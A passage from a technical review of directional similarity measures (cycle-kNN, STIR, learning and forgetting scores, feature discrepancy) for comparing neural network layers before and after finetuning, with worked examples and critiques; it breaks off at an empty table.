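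The result also depends on how we measure distance. Umar and colleagues note that rotating a layer or rescaling all of it leaves the Information Imbalance unchanged. Rescaling a single unit can change it, because a unit with very large activations can largely determine which images are neighbours. Vision transformers often have such units, and de Paolis and colleagues clipped the extreme activations before comparing the networks. If finetuning creates an outlier unit, the score may change a lot even if every other feature is intact. Cosine distance, which compares only the directions of activation vectors, can also give different neighbours from the Euclidean distance that Cheng and colleagues used.

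Small samples make the measure noisy. Mahaut and Baroni computed it on ten random subsets of their images and found that the spread between subsets stopped falling at about 10,000 images. Even when the spread is small, the value can change with sample size, because adding images brings the nearest neighbours closer. Values from samples of very different sizes are therefore hard to compare, and both directions should use the same images.

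### Round trips between two layers

Cycle-kNN also uses nearest neighbours, but makes a round trip through both layers. *The Wittgensteinian Representation Hypothesis* uses it to look for a direction in which networks become alike. To compute the score from $X$ to $Y$, start with an image, find its $k$ nearest neighbours in $Y$, and then find the $k$ nearest neighbours of each of those in $X$. The score is the share of images that turn up again in the second step:

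$$s(X \to Y) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\,i \in \mathrm{kNN}_X(\mathrm{kNN}_Y(i))\,\big].$$

The directional gap is $s(X \to Y) - s(Y \to X)$. The paper interprets a positive gap as evidence that $Y$ has the more stable neighbourhoods. It compares 58 networks trained on images, text or point clouds, which describe objects as sets of points in space. With $k = 10$, the averages were:

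| $X$ and $Y$ | $s(X \to Y)$ | $s(Y \to X)$ | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images and text | 0.577 | 0.566 | +0.010 |
| Point clouds and text | 0.628 | 0.598 | +0.030 |
| Point clouds and images | 0.720 | 0.674 | +0.046 |

For images and text, the gap was positive in 530 of 638 pairs of networks. The paper concludes that other kinds of network converge towards the structure of language.

Even a consistent gap between the two scores does not show that one layer has features the other lacks, because every successful round trip in one direction has a matching trip in the other. Suppose we start at image 1, step to image 2 in $Y$, and return to image 1 in $X$. We can also start at image 2, step to image 1 in $X$, and return to image 2 in $Y$. Both directions therefore always have the same number of successful trips. The scores can differ only because each image counts once, no matter how many successful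 trips start from it.

The paper's proof of asymmetry, an example with six points and $k = 2$, illustrates this. Six trips succeed in each direction. They start from five different points in one direction, giving a score of 5/6, and from three in the other, giving 1/2. The gap between the scores measures how evenly the successful trips are spread over the images. No trip from a point can succeed if that point is not among the nearest neighbours of any other point in the return layer, whatever features the two layers share.

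With $k = 1$, each image has at most one possible trip, and the paper proves that the gap must therefore be zero when no distances are tied. But the paper also reports a positive gap at $k = 1$ for all three comparisons, which conflicts with the proof unless ties explain it. In the four-feature example, the gap at $k = 1$ would be zero in cases (a), (b) and (c).

The paper attributes the gap to density, meaning how close together a network places its inputs. It supports this with tests on artificial data, in which spreading out one space was enough to produce a gap. However, the tests spread out that space by adding more noise to it. Multiplying all its distances by five would also spread it out, but would leave every point's nearest neighbours unchanged and produce no gap. The tests therefore show that noisy neighbourhoods can cause a gap even when no feature has been learned or forgotten.

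A directional variant of CKA agreed with cycle-kNN for images and text but gave the opposite result for point clouds and images. According to the paper, this variant is sensitive to differences in layer width.

The 58 networks include three versions of CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, both before and after finetuning. The paper compares each version with language models but does not use cycle-kNN to compare a finetuned version with its original. The average gap towards language rose after finetuning in all three, from 0.001 to 0.005, from 0.005 to 0.007 and from 0.005 to 0.016. Each score is the best over all pairs of layers, so the scores for the two directions may come from different layers. We therefore cannot tell from the rise whether finetuning added features to CLIP or removed them.

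## Testing one network on inputs that another cannot tell apart

Regression and neighbour ranks both compare how two layers respond to a fixed set of real images, so they cannot easily separate features that always occur together in those images. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) gives the example of dog fur and dog ears. If every furry animal in the set also has visible ears, a finetuned layer that has lost its fur feature but still responds to ears will seem to have kept both. Similarity through inverted representations (STIR), which Nanda and colleagues proposed in 2022, avoids this by generating new images in which one feature can appear without the other.

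### How STIR works

STIR takes one network as the reference, $m_1$, and tests a second network, $m_2$, on images that the reference cannot tell apart.

1. Take a batch of real images $X$ and record how the chosen layer of $m_1$ responds to each.
2. For each real image $x$, start from random pixels and adjust them by gradient descent until the layer responds to the new image $x'$ almost as it does to $x$. This is called representation inversion, and $x'$ is an identically represented input.
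3. Feed the real images $X$ and the generated images $X'$ to $m_2$.
4. Use CKA to score how alike the two sets of responses in $m_2$ are. Repeat with $k$ batches and average the scores.

$$\mathrm{STIR}(m_2 \mid m_1) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{X'} \mathrm{CKA}\big(m_2(X),\, m_2(X')\big), \qquad m_1(X') \approx m_1(X)$$

The bar means "given". An exact match is rarely achievable, so Nanda and colleagues accept an image if $\|m_1(x') - m_1(x)\| / \|m_1(x)\|$ is below a small tolerance $\delta$.

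STIR uses CKA, which is symmetric, but STIR itself is directional because the generated images depend on what the reference network is invariant to. Suppose finetuning on satellite images has removed the fur feature, so the finetuned layer is now invariant to fur. With that layer as the reference, a generated image can match a photograph of a dog without containing any fur, because gradient descent only has to reproduce what the layer responds to. The pretrained layer still responds to fur and reacts differently to the two images, which lowers STIR(pretrained | finetuned). If finetuning had added a feature instead, the finetuned layer would have lost an invariance.

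The table gives STIR for the four-feature example, assuming that the generated images match the real ones exactly at the reference layer, and that any feature missing from the reference varies as much as usual but independently of its value in the real images.

| Change | CKA | STIR(pretrained given finetuned) | STIR(finetuned given pretrained) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Two features forgotten | 0.71 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
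| (b) Four features added | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| (c) One feature replaced | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

These are the same values as the two factors of CKA², but rescaling a whole layer no longer changes them, because both sets of responses come from the same layer and its scale cancels.

For a faded feature, the result depends on the tolerance. If finetuning shrinks one of the four features to strength 0.01, generated images can fail to reproduce it at all and still change the finetuned layer's responses by only about 8%. With a tolerance of 10%, such images would count as matches, and STIR(pretrained | finetuned) would be 0.75, as if the feature had disappeared. Requiring an exact match would give 1 instead.

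### Why ordinary similarity scores cannot measure shared invariance

Nanda and colleagues give three arguments. The first is that ordinary scores compare two networks, whereas an invariance concerns a single network, which should respond the same way before and after a change to the input. The four-feature example supports this. Klabunde and colleagues also use generated images, but they compare two networks' responses to those images rather than one network's responses to real and generated images. Under the table's assumptions, their procedure gives 0.71 in all three cases, whichever network generated the images.

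STIR does not fully test for identical responses either, because CKA centres each set of responses separately and ignores rotation and overall scale. Suppose the second network has a feature that detects static and shifts the network's responses to all the generated images by the same amount. Centring removes this shift, so STIR can still be 1. Measuring the distance between the network's responses to the two images in each pair would reveal the shift.

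The second argument is that ordinary scores are observational: they are computed from recorded activations, without running the networks on altered inputs. But an invariance concerns what happens when the input is altered, and a central result in causal inference is that observational data alone cannot determine the effects of interventions. This objection also applies to regression and the Information Imbalance, even though both are asymmetric.

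The third argument is that symmetric scores have no direction. The constant network from the earlier example responds identically to every input, so it has all the invariances of any other network, but a non-constant network does not have all the invariances of the constant one.

STIR works in only one direction of this example. When the constant network is the reference, every image already matches perfectly, so the generated images remain random noise. The other network will usually respond quite differently to noise than to photographs, so the score will be low, as it should be. When the constant network is the one being tested, the score should be 1, but all its centred activations are zero and CKA becomes 0/0. A nearly constant layer causes a related problem, because CKA scales up any tiny variation that remains.

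### Ordinary and robust networks

Nanda and colleagues tested STIR on ResNet18 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. Some were trained normally, and others, the robust networks, were trained adversarially to resist small, misleading changes to the input. The table compares the layers just before the output on 1,000 images, averaged over five runs.

| Networks A and B | CKA | STIR(A given B) | STIR(B given A) |
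|---|---|---|---|
| Both ordinary | 0.967 | 0.605 | 0.562 |
| Both robust | 0.937 | 0.934 | 0.939 |
| A robust, B ordinary | 0.536 | 0.405 | 0.509 |

The two ordinary networks differ only in their random starting weights. They respond to real photographs in almost the same way, but their responses are much less similar on images generated so that one of the two networks cannot tell them apart. They also predicted the same class for only 52% of the images generated using one network and 35% of those generated using the other, compared with about 90% in both cases for the robust pair.

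In the mixed pair, the robust network distinguishes many images that the ordinary network treats alike, and the reverse is less common. The difference between the two directions is 0.104, compared with 0.043 for the ordinary pair, even though nothing about the ordinary networks' training favours either one. A difference of 0.04 would therefore be weak evidence that a finetuned network had lost more than it gained.

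Nanda and colleagues also looked for images that leave one network's representation unchanged but greatly change the other's, and measured how far they had to alter the original pixels. The two robust networks needed an average change of 16 to 17, about twice the 8.6 for the ordinary pair, which fits their higher STIR. But within the mixed pair, the direction with the lower STIR (0.405) needed the larger change, 19.3, compared with 7.4 for the direction with a STIR of 0.509. Robust networks are designed to be hard to disturb, so this check seems to measure robustness as well as shared invariance.

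Nanda and colleagues reasoned that if robustness adds useful invariances, a less robust network should score higher on inputs that a more robust one cannot tell apart than the more robust network does in the reverse test. They tested this with three networks whose accuracy on deliberately misleading images was 51.5%, 34.6% and 0%.

| Robust accuracy of the two networks | CKA | STIR(less robust given more robust) | STIR(more robust given less robust) |
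|---|---|---|---|
| 51.5% and 34.6% | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| 51.5% and 0% | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| 34.6% and 0% | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.34 |

All three pairs came out as predicted, possibly because the two directions are not equally hard tests. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019) found that images generated from robust networks tend to resemble the originals in content. A second network may therefore represent a generated image and its original similarly because they look alike. If finetuning makes a network less robust, STIR(pretrained | finetuned) could fall because the generated images look stranger, even if the finetuned layer still has every feature that a person would name.

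In the experiment closest to finetuning, Nanda and colleagues added training data in steps of 5,000 images, from 5,000 to 45,000, with 100 passes through the data at each step. STIR between consecutive networks rose in both directions and then levelled off. They interpret this as diminishing returns from more data. But the first addition doubles the training set and the last enlarges it by only an eighth, so we would expect consecutive networks to become more alike anyway. The task also stays the same, so this is a weaker test of forgetting than a switch from animals to farmland.

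Between ordinary networks with different starting weights, STIR was high in the early layers and lower in the later ones. Adversarial training made it high in every layer. Three kinds of adversarial training gave ResNet18 similar robustness, but networks trained in different ways scored only about 0.5 against each other.

### How the generated images affect the score

Many different images can produce the same response in the reference layer, and STIR samples only a few of them. Nanda and colleagues also tried choosing the worst ones. They changed the quantity that gradient descent minimises to

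$$\|m_1(x') - m_1(x)\| - \|m_2(x') - m_2(x)\|,$$

which keeps the reference layer's response close to the original while pushing the second network's response as far away as possible. Every score in the first table then fell to between 0.05 and 0.10, including those of the robust pair, which had been above 0.93. Nanda and colleagues consider this version too pessimistic for comparing networks and use the ordinary one everywhere else.

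The four-feature example helps explain the drop. In case (a), STIR(pretrained | finetuned) is 0.50 if the two lost features vary at their usual strength in the generated images. It falls to 0.07 if they vary at strength 10 and rises to 0.71 if they do not vary at all. The finetuned layer has lost the same two features for all three scores, so we cannot work out the proportion of lost features from STIR unless we know how strongly those features vary in the generated images.

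Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?*, had already found a similar dependence when they compared networks with people. They counted how often a generated image looked closer to the original than to the noise it started from. For most of these judgements they used an automatic measure of visual similarity, after checking that it ranked networks much as paid annotators did. They generated images with no extra condition, with one that favours natural-looking images, and with one that favours images unlike the original.

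| CIFAR-10 network | No extra condition | Natural-looking images favoured | Unlike images favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet18 | 63% | 79% | 0.3% |
| Robust InceptionV3 | 23% | 65% | 3% |
| Robust VGG16 | 0.3% | 41% | 1% |
| Ordinary ResNet18 | 0% | 21% | 1% |

The gap between the robust ResNet18 and InceptionV3 is 40 points without an extra condition but only 14 when the method favours natural-looking images. Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues recommend using no extra condition when comparing networks, and the ordinary version of STIR uses none. Conditions that favour natural images come from research with a different aim. *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* (2014), an early paper on representation inversion, preferred to set the strength of its condition by eye because the goal was to produce visually meaningful images.

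The starting image may also matter. Nanda and colleagues report that random starting pixels give fairly stable estimates. Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues found that the choice of starting noise made little difference, but their published comparison covers only two kinds of noise, under the condition that favours unlike images, where nearly all scores are close to zero anyway. Klabunde and colleagues instead started from a photograph of a different class. With ordinary networks, the finished image looked almost identical to that photograph, while with robust networks it acquired visible parts of the target, such as the fins and texture of a fish, though not the dark background.

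Images generated from noise can also be very unlike anything in the training data. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) generated such images from many vision networks. Many of those generated from late layers looked like noise, and people recognised them at close to chance. Changing the optimisation method altered their appearance somewhat but did not make them recognisable. People were better at recognising images that other networks could also recognise, which suggests that much of the problem comes from invariances specific to one network.

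Later methods find different images. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) matched the late layers of several networks at once, switching between networks every few steps, and obtained natural-looking, recognisable images. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) searched without gradients and, at every depth, found images much further from the original than gradient descent did. For the late layers of ordinary networks, other networks also recognised these images more easily than those found by gradient descent. So gradient descent from noise finds only some of the images that a layer treats as the same, and those may not be typical.

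This weakens STIR more as an absolute measure than as a way to compare networks. Using CKA and three other symmetric scores, Klabunde and colleagues found that robust networks respond more similarly than ordinary ones to generated images on three datasets. *If you've trained one you've trained them all* (2022) also used image inversion and found that robust and ordinary networks overlap asymmetrically. For finetuning, it is safest to generate images the same way for both directions, then repeat the comparison with another way of generating them. If the larger loss is then in the other direction, the method of generating images is probably responsible.

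A low score can also mean that gradient descent failed to find a good match. Feather and colleagues guarded against this by requiring each matched pair to be much closer than random pairs of training examples, and by checking that the network assigned the generated image to the same class as the original. Another check compares the reference network with itself. STIR should then be 1, so a lower value shows how much poor matching reduces the score.

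### Computing cost

CKA gets the activations of every layer from one pass of each image through each network, whereas STIR needs a separate optimisation for each image at each reference layer. Merlin and colleagues used 500 images, 50 optimisation steps and three repetitions, which amounts to 75,000 forward and backward passes for a single reference layer. Covering the twelve layers of a vision transformer in both directions takes 1.8 million, compared with 1,000 forward passes for CKA on the same 500 images. STIR is manageable for small image classifiers but takes a lot of compute for large networks or for tracking changes throughout finetuning.

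### Why STIR does not carry over easily to text

Gradient descent can change an image's pixels by small amounts, but it cannot do this to text because words are discrete. It could adjust the continuous vectors that a language model uses to represent words, but the result would usually not correspond to any text.

There is also a theoretical obstacle to finding texts that a language model cannot tell apart. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that transformer language models map different texts to different internal activations. They ran billions of tests on six models without finding two texts with the same activations, and they give an algorithm that reconstructs the exact text from its activations. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension of the proof to the probabilities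 that a model assigns to the next token.

Under the strict definition, such a model represents no other text identically to the original. The second model would therefore receive the same text twice, and STIR would always be 1, however much finetuning had changed. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) makes the same point about text recovery, where there is a single correct answer and the difficulty is computing it efficiently.

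A looser tolerance would let us include other texts, but the score would then depend on how much difference we chose to ignore. We could instead choose the changes by hand, as Luo, Lee and colleagues did by swapping synonyms. This can show whether a finetuned model has lost a particular invariance, but we cannot use it to find invariances that nobody thought to test.

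## Learning and forgetting scores for finetuned vision transformers

Merlin and colleagues turned STIR into two scores for finetuning, one for learning and one for forgetting. The scores are easy to misread because they measure invariances instead of features, and a layer that loses a feature gains an invariance.

### The two scores

STIR(A | B) measures how similarly layer A responds to real images and to generated images that layer B treats as the same. For one layer before and after finetuning, Merlin and colleagues define

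$$\text{forgetting} = 1 - \mathrm{STIR}(\text{finetuned} \mid \text{pretrained})$$

$$\text{learning} = 1 - \mathrm{STIR}(\text{pretrained} \mid \text{finetuned})$$

Forgetting is high when the finetuned layer distinguishes between images that the pretrained layer treated alike, which means the network has lost an invariance. Learning is high when the finetuned layer responds similarly to images that the pretrained layer distinguished, which means the network has gained an invariance.

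The comparison measure is CKA divergence, which is one minus the CKA between the two layers. CKA is the symmetric measure that Ramasesh and colleagues used to locate forgetting in the later layers.

The 1 in the formulas stands for the STIR of a layer with itself. The true value is below 1 because the matches are imperfect, so both scores include some matching error.

### Losing a feature counts as learning

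Suppose finetuning only removes information. We can then work out the finetuned layer's response to any image from the pretrained layer's response, so $f_{\text{fine}}(x) = g(f_{\text{pre}}(x))$ for some function $g$. If a real image $x$ and a generated image $x'$ produce the same response in the pretrained layer, then

$$f_{\text{fine}}(x') = g(f_{\text{pre}}(x')) = g(f_{\text{pre}}(x)) = f_{\text{fine}}(x),$$

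and they also produce the same response in the finetuned layer. Forgetting is therefore 0, however much information $g$ discards. The loss lowers STIR(pretrained | finetuned) instead, as in the fur example, and so raises the learning score.

By the same argument in reverse, a layer that keeps everything and adds new features has a learning score of 0 and a positive forgetting score.

The table applies this to the four-feature example, under the same assumptions as the earlier STIR table. The regression columns show how much the network lost and gained.

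| Change | Features lost (1 − retained share) | New features (1 − inherited share) | Learning | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Two features forgotten | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| (b) Four features added | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| (c) One feature replaced | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

In case (a), the finetuned layer responds to two features, so the generated images reproduce only those two. The pretrained layer responds to two matching features and two unrelated ones, which gives a STIR of $2/(2 \times 2) = 0.5$ and a learning score of 0.5, even though the network has learned no new feature. Only the nonzero values in the table depend on how much the missing features vary.

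In an extreme case, if finetuning destroyed all but one of a layer's 1,000 equally strong features, the forgetting score would still be 0 and the learning score would be 0.999.

This derivation follows from the definitions, but Merlin and colleagues do not discuss it. Their labels are correct if we read them strictly as statements about invariances. Some invariances are real achievements, since a network needs features that stay the same across poses to recognise a dog in any pose. But STIR scores a network just as highly when it has simply stopped responding to something.

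Whether an invariance helps depends on the next task. In *Understanding the Role of Invariance in Transfer Learning* (2024), networks were pretrained on artificial images and then trained on a new task with every layer frozen except the output layer. Training usually converged slowly when the pretrained invariances differed from those the new task needed, and much faster when they matched. The slow convergence is what one would expect if the frozen layers had dropped information the new task required, since a new output layer cannot recover it.

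Merlin and colleagues suggest that a network with limited capacity may forget old invariances to make room for new ones. But dropping a feature frees capacity and creates an invariance rather than removing one.

### Networks, tasks and the size of the scores

The study used a twelve-layer vision transformer that splits images of 224 by 224 pixels into patches of 32 by 32. Merlin and colleagues took one network pretrained on ImageNet from a software library and trained others on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. They then finetuned these networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, EuroSAT or a dataset of pet photographs.

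The finetuning task was either classification or reconstruction. In reconstruction, a decoder rebuilds the original image from the transformer's activations, and training reduces the average absolute error per pixel. All the networks had been pretrained on classification, so finetuning on reconstruction changed the task as well as the data.

Each score is the average of three runs of STIR with 500 images and 50 optimisation steps. The runs do not repeat the finetuning, so we cannot tell how much the scores would vary between finetuning runs.

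We also need some idea of what counts as a high score. The scores for finetuning on CIFAR-10 range from roughly 0.1 to 0.5. The same formulas give 0.40 and 0.44 for the two ordinary ResNets of Nanda and colleagues, which differ only in their random starting weights. The comparison is loose because those are different networks, trained separately, but it shows that scores of this size can arise without any change of task.

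### Classification and reconstruction

For classification on CIFAR-10, both scores were moderate in the first layers, fell until layer 5, and then rose to slightly above their initial level. The correlation between the two scores was 0.97 for both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Measuring both directions added little for these networks, since either score alone would have been enough to identify nearly the same layers.

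The correlations were lower under reconstruction, at 0.86 for CIFAR-10 and 0.88 for CIFAR-100. Forgetting rose steadily in layers 3 to 5 while learning stayed level, and learning fell in layers 9 to 12 while forgetting stayed level. Learning was higher in every layer than under classification.

Merlin and colleagues conclude from this that a new task can require new invariances. They also conclude that a lower-level task can cause forgetting in earlier layers, since forgetting began to rise at layer 3 for reconstruction and at layer 5 for classification.

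The rise from layer 3 means that the finetuned layers contain more and more features that the pretrained layers lack, so what the paper describes as earlier forgetting looks more like earlier learning. This makes sense because a classifier gradually discards exact colours and positions, which a network needs to rebuild the image. The deeper the layer, the more of this detail finetuning has to put back.

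The high learning scores are harder to explain. If a finetuned layer preserved the whole image, its learning score would be 0, because every pretrained feature can be computed from the image. So either the finetuned layers discard much of the image, or 50 steps of gradient descent leave traces of noise in the generated images that the pretrained layers respond to.

This also shows a limit of the learning score as a measure of lost features. A layer that only copied the pixels would count as having lost nothing, even if later layers could not easily extract the old features from it. The unlimited predictor in the regression section had the same weakness.

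### Early layers and leftover noise

The learning and forgetting scores disagreed most with CKA in the early layers. For classification on CIFAR-10, CKA divergence was almost zero in these layers, but learning and forgetting were nearly as high as in the last layers. Merlin and colleagues conclude that early layers adapt, perhaps because the images change from ImageNet's to CIFAR-10's, and that CKA does not detect this adaptation.

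If the learning and forgetting scores are right, we can't safely infer from high CKA that a finetuned network has kept its old features, though this inference is often made. For example, *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols* (2026) reports high CKA in the first layer of finetuned networks and takes it to mean that "foundational features are preserved".

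Another possible explanation involves how STIR generates images. A patch of 32 by 32 pixels in three colours consists of 3,072 numbers. Vision transformers of this kind often begin with a linear map that turns each patch into 768 numbers. Each patch can then change in at least 2,304 independent directions without affecting the network. Photographs probably vary little in most of these directions, which would mainly describe fine differences between neighbouring pixels.

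But the generated images start as random pixels, and gradient descent does not change the noise in these directions. If finetuning changes the linear map even slightly, the finetuned layer responds to some of that noise.

We can see the effect by adding ten features of strength 0.01 to the four-feature layer. On real images CKA is 0.9999. If the noise makes those ten features vary with strength 1 in the generated images, then

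$$\mathrm{STIR}(\text{finetuned} \mid \text{pretrained}) \approx \frac{4}{\sqrt{4}\,\sqrt{14}} = 0.53,$$

and forgetting is 0.47. A change that is nearly invisible on photographs would give one of the higher scores in the study.

On this account, the early layers did change, but mostly in how they respond to images they would not receive in practice. The linear probes that Davari, Asadi and colleagues trained on early ResNet blocks support this account, since accuracy on the old task changed by only about one point. This does not prove that noise caused the early-layer scores. One could test that by starting gradient descent from a different photograph, as Klabunde and colleagues did, and seeing whether the scores fall.

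### ImageNet against CIFAR pretraining

Merlin and colleagues next kept the finetuning task fixed and started the network from ImageNet training, training on the other CIFAR dataset, or random weights. In layers 1 to 6, both kinds of pretrained network had much lower learning and forgetting scores than the randomly initialized network. In layers 7 to 12, the ImageNet network had the lowest scores by a clear margin.

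CKA divergence ranked the two pretrained networks in the opposite order, with more change after ImageNet pretraining than after CIFAR pretraining. The paper concludes that ImageNet pretraining gives the later layers more useful invariances and that CKA captures only some of the effects of pretraining.

The claim about usefulness does not fit the test accuracies in the paper's own appendix:

| Starting point | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
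|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 97% | 86% |
| The other CIFAR dataset | 99% | 91% |
| Random weights | 98% | 92% |

The ImageNet network did worst on both datasets. Its low scores may show that finetuning preserved its later layers, but preserving them did not make the network more accurate.

The networks probably differ in training method as well as pretraining data, because only the ImageNet network came ready-made. The comparison of ordinary and adversarially trained ResNets showed that training method has a large effect on STIR, so we can't say which of the two rankings better reflects what ImageNet pretraining did.

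The reversal between features and invariances shows most clearly in the network with random starting weights. It had higher forgetting scores than the pretrained networks in every layer, although it had learned nothing before training that it could forget. Training removed the arbitrary invariances that the random weights happened to produce, so the network lost invariances by learning features.

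### Did invariances move to other layers?

An invariance that disappears from one layer may turn up in another. To look for this, Merlin and colleagues define Invariance Flow. For layer $i$ of the pretrained network and layer $j$ of the finetuned network, it is

$$\text{Flow}(i \to j) = \mathrm{STIR}(\text{fine}_j \mid \text{pre}_i) - \mathrm{STIR}(\text{fine}_i \mid \text{pre}_i).$$

A positive value means that finetuned layer $j$ shares more of pretrained layer $i$'s invariances than finetuned layer $i$ does. The paper calls this compression if $j$ is closer to the input than $i$, and expansion if $j$ is further away.

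After classification finetuning on CIFAR-10, the invariances of pretrained layers 6 to 12 corresponded best to finetuned layers 4 to 8. After reconstruction finetuning, the invariances of the deeper pretrained layers corresponded best to finetuned layers 3 to 6, and the invariances of the first two layers also spread to deeper layers. Merlin and colleagues suggest that compressing the pretrained invariances into fewer layers leaves the later layers free to learn what the new task needs.

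The differences behind this are small:

| Finetuning | Largest positive flow | From pretrained layer | To finetuned layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 classification | 0.06 | 9 | 6 |
| CIFAR-10 reconstruction | 0.07 | 7 | 3 |
| CIFAR-100 classification | 0.04 | 12 | 4, 5 and 8 |
| CIFAR-100 reconstruction | 0.10 | 7 | 3 |

Nanda and colleagues reported a spread of up to 0.02 between repeated STIR measurements, and each flow value is the difference between two such measurements. Positive values cluster in neighbouring layers, so they are probably not all noise. But for CIFAR-100 classification the evidence for compression is weak, and no finetuned layer matched the invariances of pretrained layer 8 better than layer 8 did.

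A more basic problem is that Invariance Flow ignores where the invariance was before finetuning. Suppose pretrained layer 6 already has a STIR of 0.75 on images generated from pretrained layer 9. Finetuning changes layer 9, whose STIR drops from 1 to 0.70, but not layer 6. The flow from layer 9 to layer 6 is then $0.75 - 0.70 = 0.05$, even though no invariance has moved between them.

This could well explain the classification result. The two scores were lowest around layer 5, so the middle layers changed least, and the invariances appeared to move to these layers.

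To detect a real move, we would have to compare layer 6 with its own earlier state:

$$\mathrm{STIR}(\text{fine}_6 \mid \text{pre}_9) - \mathrm{STIR}(\text{pre}_6 \mid \text{pre}_9).$$

The general version of the forgetting score contains this difference with the opposite sign, but Merlin and colleagues report forgetting only for matching layers.

### Forgetting and robustness during finetuning

Merlin and colleagues also tracked the scores over 100 epochs of finetuning on CIFAR-10. Test accuracy rose throughout, but learning and forgetting in the later layers peaked early and then declined. Accuracy on heavily corrupted test images peaked at about the same time.

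They therefore looked for a summary of the scores that would track robustness, meaning average accuracy on corrupted test images. The best summary was the standard deviation of forgetting across layers 2 to 12. The table gives its correlation with robustness across epochs, along with the best results for CKA divergence and for subspace similarity, which compares the main directions of variation in two layers.

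| Measure | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of forgetting across layers 2 to 12 | 0.78 | 0.877 |
| CKA divergence | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Subspace similarity | 0.44 | 0.69 |

If this held up, one could stop finetuning when the spread is greatest and get a more robust network without testing it on corrupted images, but there are several reasons for caution.

The first row is the best of 352 summaries, which combined the two scores and the layers in different ways, while the CKA row is the best of only 88. A wider search tends to find a higher correlation even if the underlying measure is no better. Merlin and colleagues applied a Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence the more hypotheses one tests, and their result easily passed. But the correction does not account for the similarity between consecutive epochs of one run, which are almost the same network, so a hundred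 epochs contain far less independent evidence than a hundred separate networks would.

They did address another objection, that the correlation might arise only because both quantities settle down towards the end of training. The correlation was at least as high when they used only the early epochs.

The main analysis used a single model. Merlin and colleagues saw similar trends in four further settings, with different learning rates and with or without data augmentation, all using stochastic gradient descent. They found no clear trend with the Adam optimiser. Since Adam and its variants are the usual choice for training transformers, the spread of forgetting is not yet a reliable signal for when to stop training.

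### Later work

Nobody seems to have replicated these experiments or applied the learning and forgetting scores to other networks. The results date from 2023 and come from small vision models, so we cannot infer from them how larger models or language models change during finetuning.

Some papers still use CKA alone. For example, *Continual pretraining Prostate MRI ViT Encoder for task alignment* (2026) uses it to compare four layers of a medical-imaging transformer after pretraining, after further pretraining and after finetuning. Dolgova and colleagues compare networks in both directions, but they match features instead of invariances, so they count a feature that disappears as missing, not as something learned.

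## Matching principal components in each direction

The feature discrepancy score of Dolgova and colleagues measures how many features of one group of networks, weighted by strength, have no counterpart in another group. If we swap the groups, it measures new features instead of missing ones. They designed the score for machine unlearning, and it needs changes before it can compare one pretrained network with one finetuned copy.

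### Finding features that recur

The score compares groups because networks trained the same way can learn different features. Jiang, Baek and Kolter (2023), in *On the Joint Interaction of Models, Data, and Features*, studied 20 image classifiers trained with different random seeds on slightly different samples of CIFAR-10. They took the 50 strongest principal components from each network's last hidden layer and grouped the components that responded alike. The 1,000 components formed 680 groups, so at least 360 of the groups contained only one component. Features present in more of the images also appeared in more of the networks.

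Dolgova and colleagues adapt this procedure:

1. Train 20 networks with different random seeds and run the same images through all of them.
2. Take the $K$ strongest response patterns from each network's last hidden layer. In the main experiment $K$ is 75, enough to capture at least 80% of the total feature strength.
3. Correlate every pattern with every pattern from the other networks, ignoring the sign. The 90th percentile of these correlations becomes the clustering threshold $\gamma_{\text{corr}}$.
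4. Group the patterns so that any two in a group correlate at least at the threshold. Each group is one feature.
5. Give the patterns in a group matching signs, average them and rescale the result to length one. This average pattern $c_t$ stands for feature $t$, and the group's average strength is $w_t$.

### Scoring the missing features

Let $\mathcal{R}$ be the reference group and $\mathcal{M}$ the group under evaluation. For each reference feature, we look through the $K$ strongest components of every network in $\mathcal{M}$ and keep the best correlation:

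$$\rho_t = \max_{\theta \in \mathcal{M},\; j \le K} \big|\operatorname{corr}(c_t, u_{\theta,j})\big|.$$

A poor match incurs a penalty between 0 and 1:

$$d_t = \sqrt{1 - \min(1,\, \rho_t/\gamma)^2}.$$

The matching threshold $\gamma$ is twice the clustering threshold, or 1 if doubling would exceed 1. If $\gamma$ were 0.6, a correlation of 0.6 or more would cost nothing, 0.48 would cost 0.60, and 0.3 would cost 0.87. The one-way discrepancy combines the penalties, weighted by strength:

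$$D(\mathcal{R}, \mathcal{M}) = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_t w_t^2\, d_t^2}{\sum_t w_t^2}}.$$

The score is 0 if every reference feature has a good match and 1 if none has any match. The weights are squared because a missing feature of strength $\lambda$ adds $\lambda^2$ to the squared difference between two Gram matrices. CKA uses the same correlations and strengths but adds them into one symmetric total.

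The two-way discrepancy also counts the features of $\mathcal{M}$ that the reference lacks:

$$D_{\leftrightarrow}(\mathcal{R}, \mathcal{M}) = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_{t \in \mathcal{R}} w_t^2\, d_t^2 + \sum_{s \in \mathcal{M}} w_s^2\, d_s^2}{\sum_{t \in \mathcal{R}} w_t^2}}.$$

### The four-feature example

The values in the next table are calculated from the invented example, with one network in each group. The strengths differ slightly so that the components are well defined, but the differences are too small to affect the values.

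| Change | Missing: $D$(pretrained, finetuned) | New: $D$(finetuned, pretrained) | Two-way, pretrained as reference |
|---|---|---|---|
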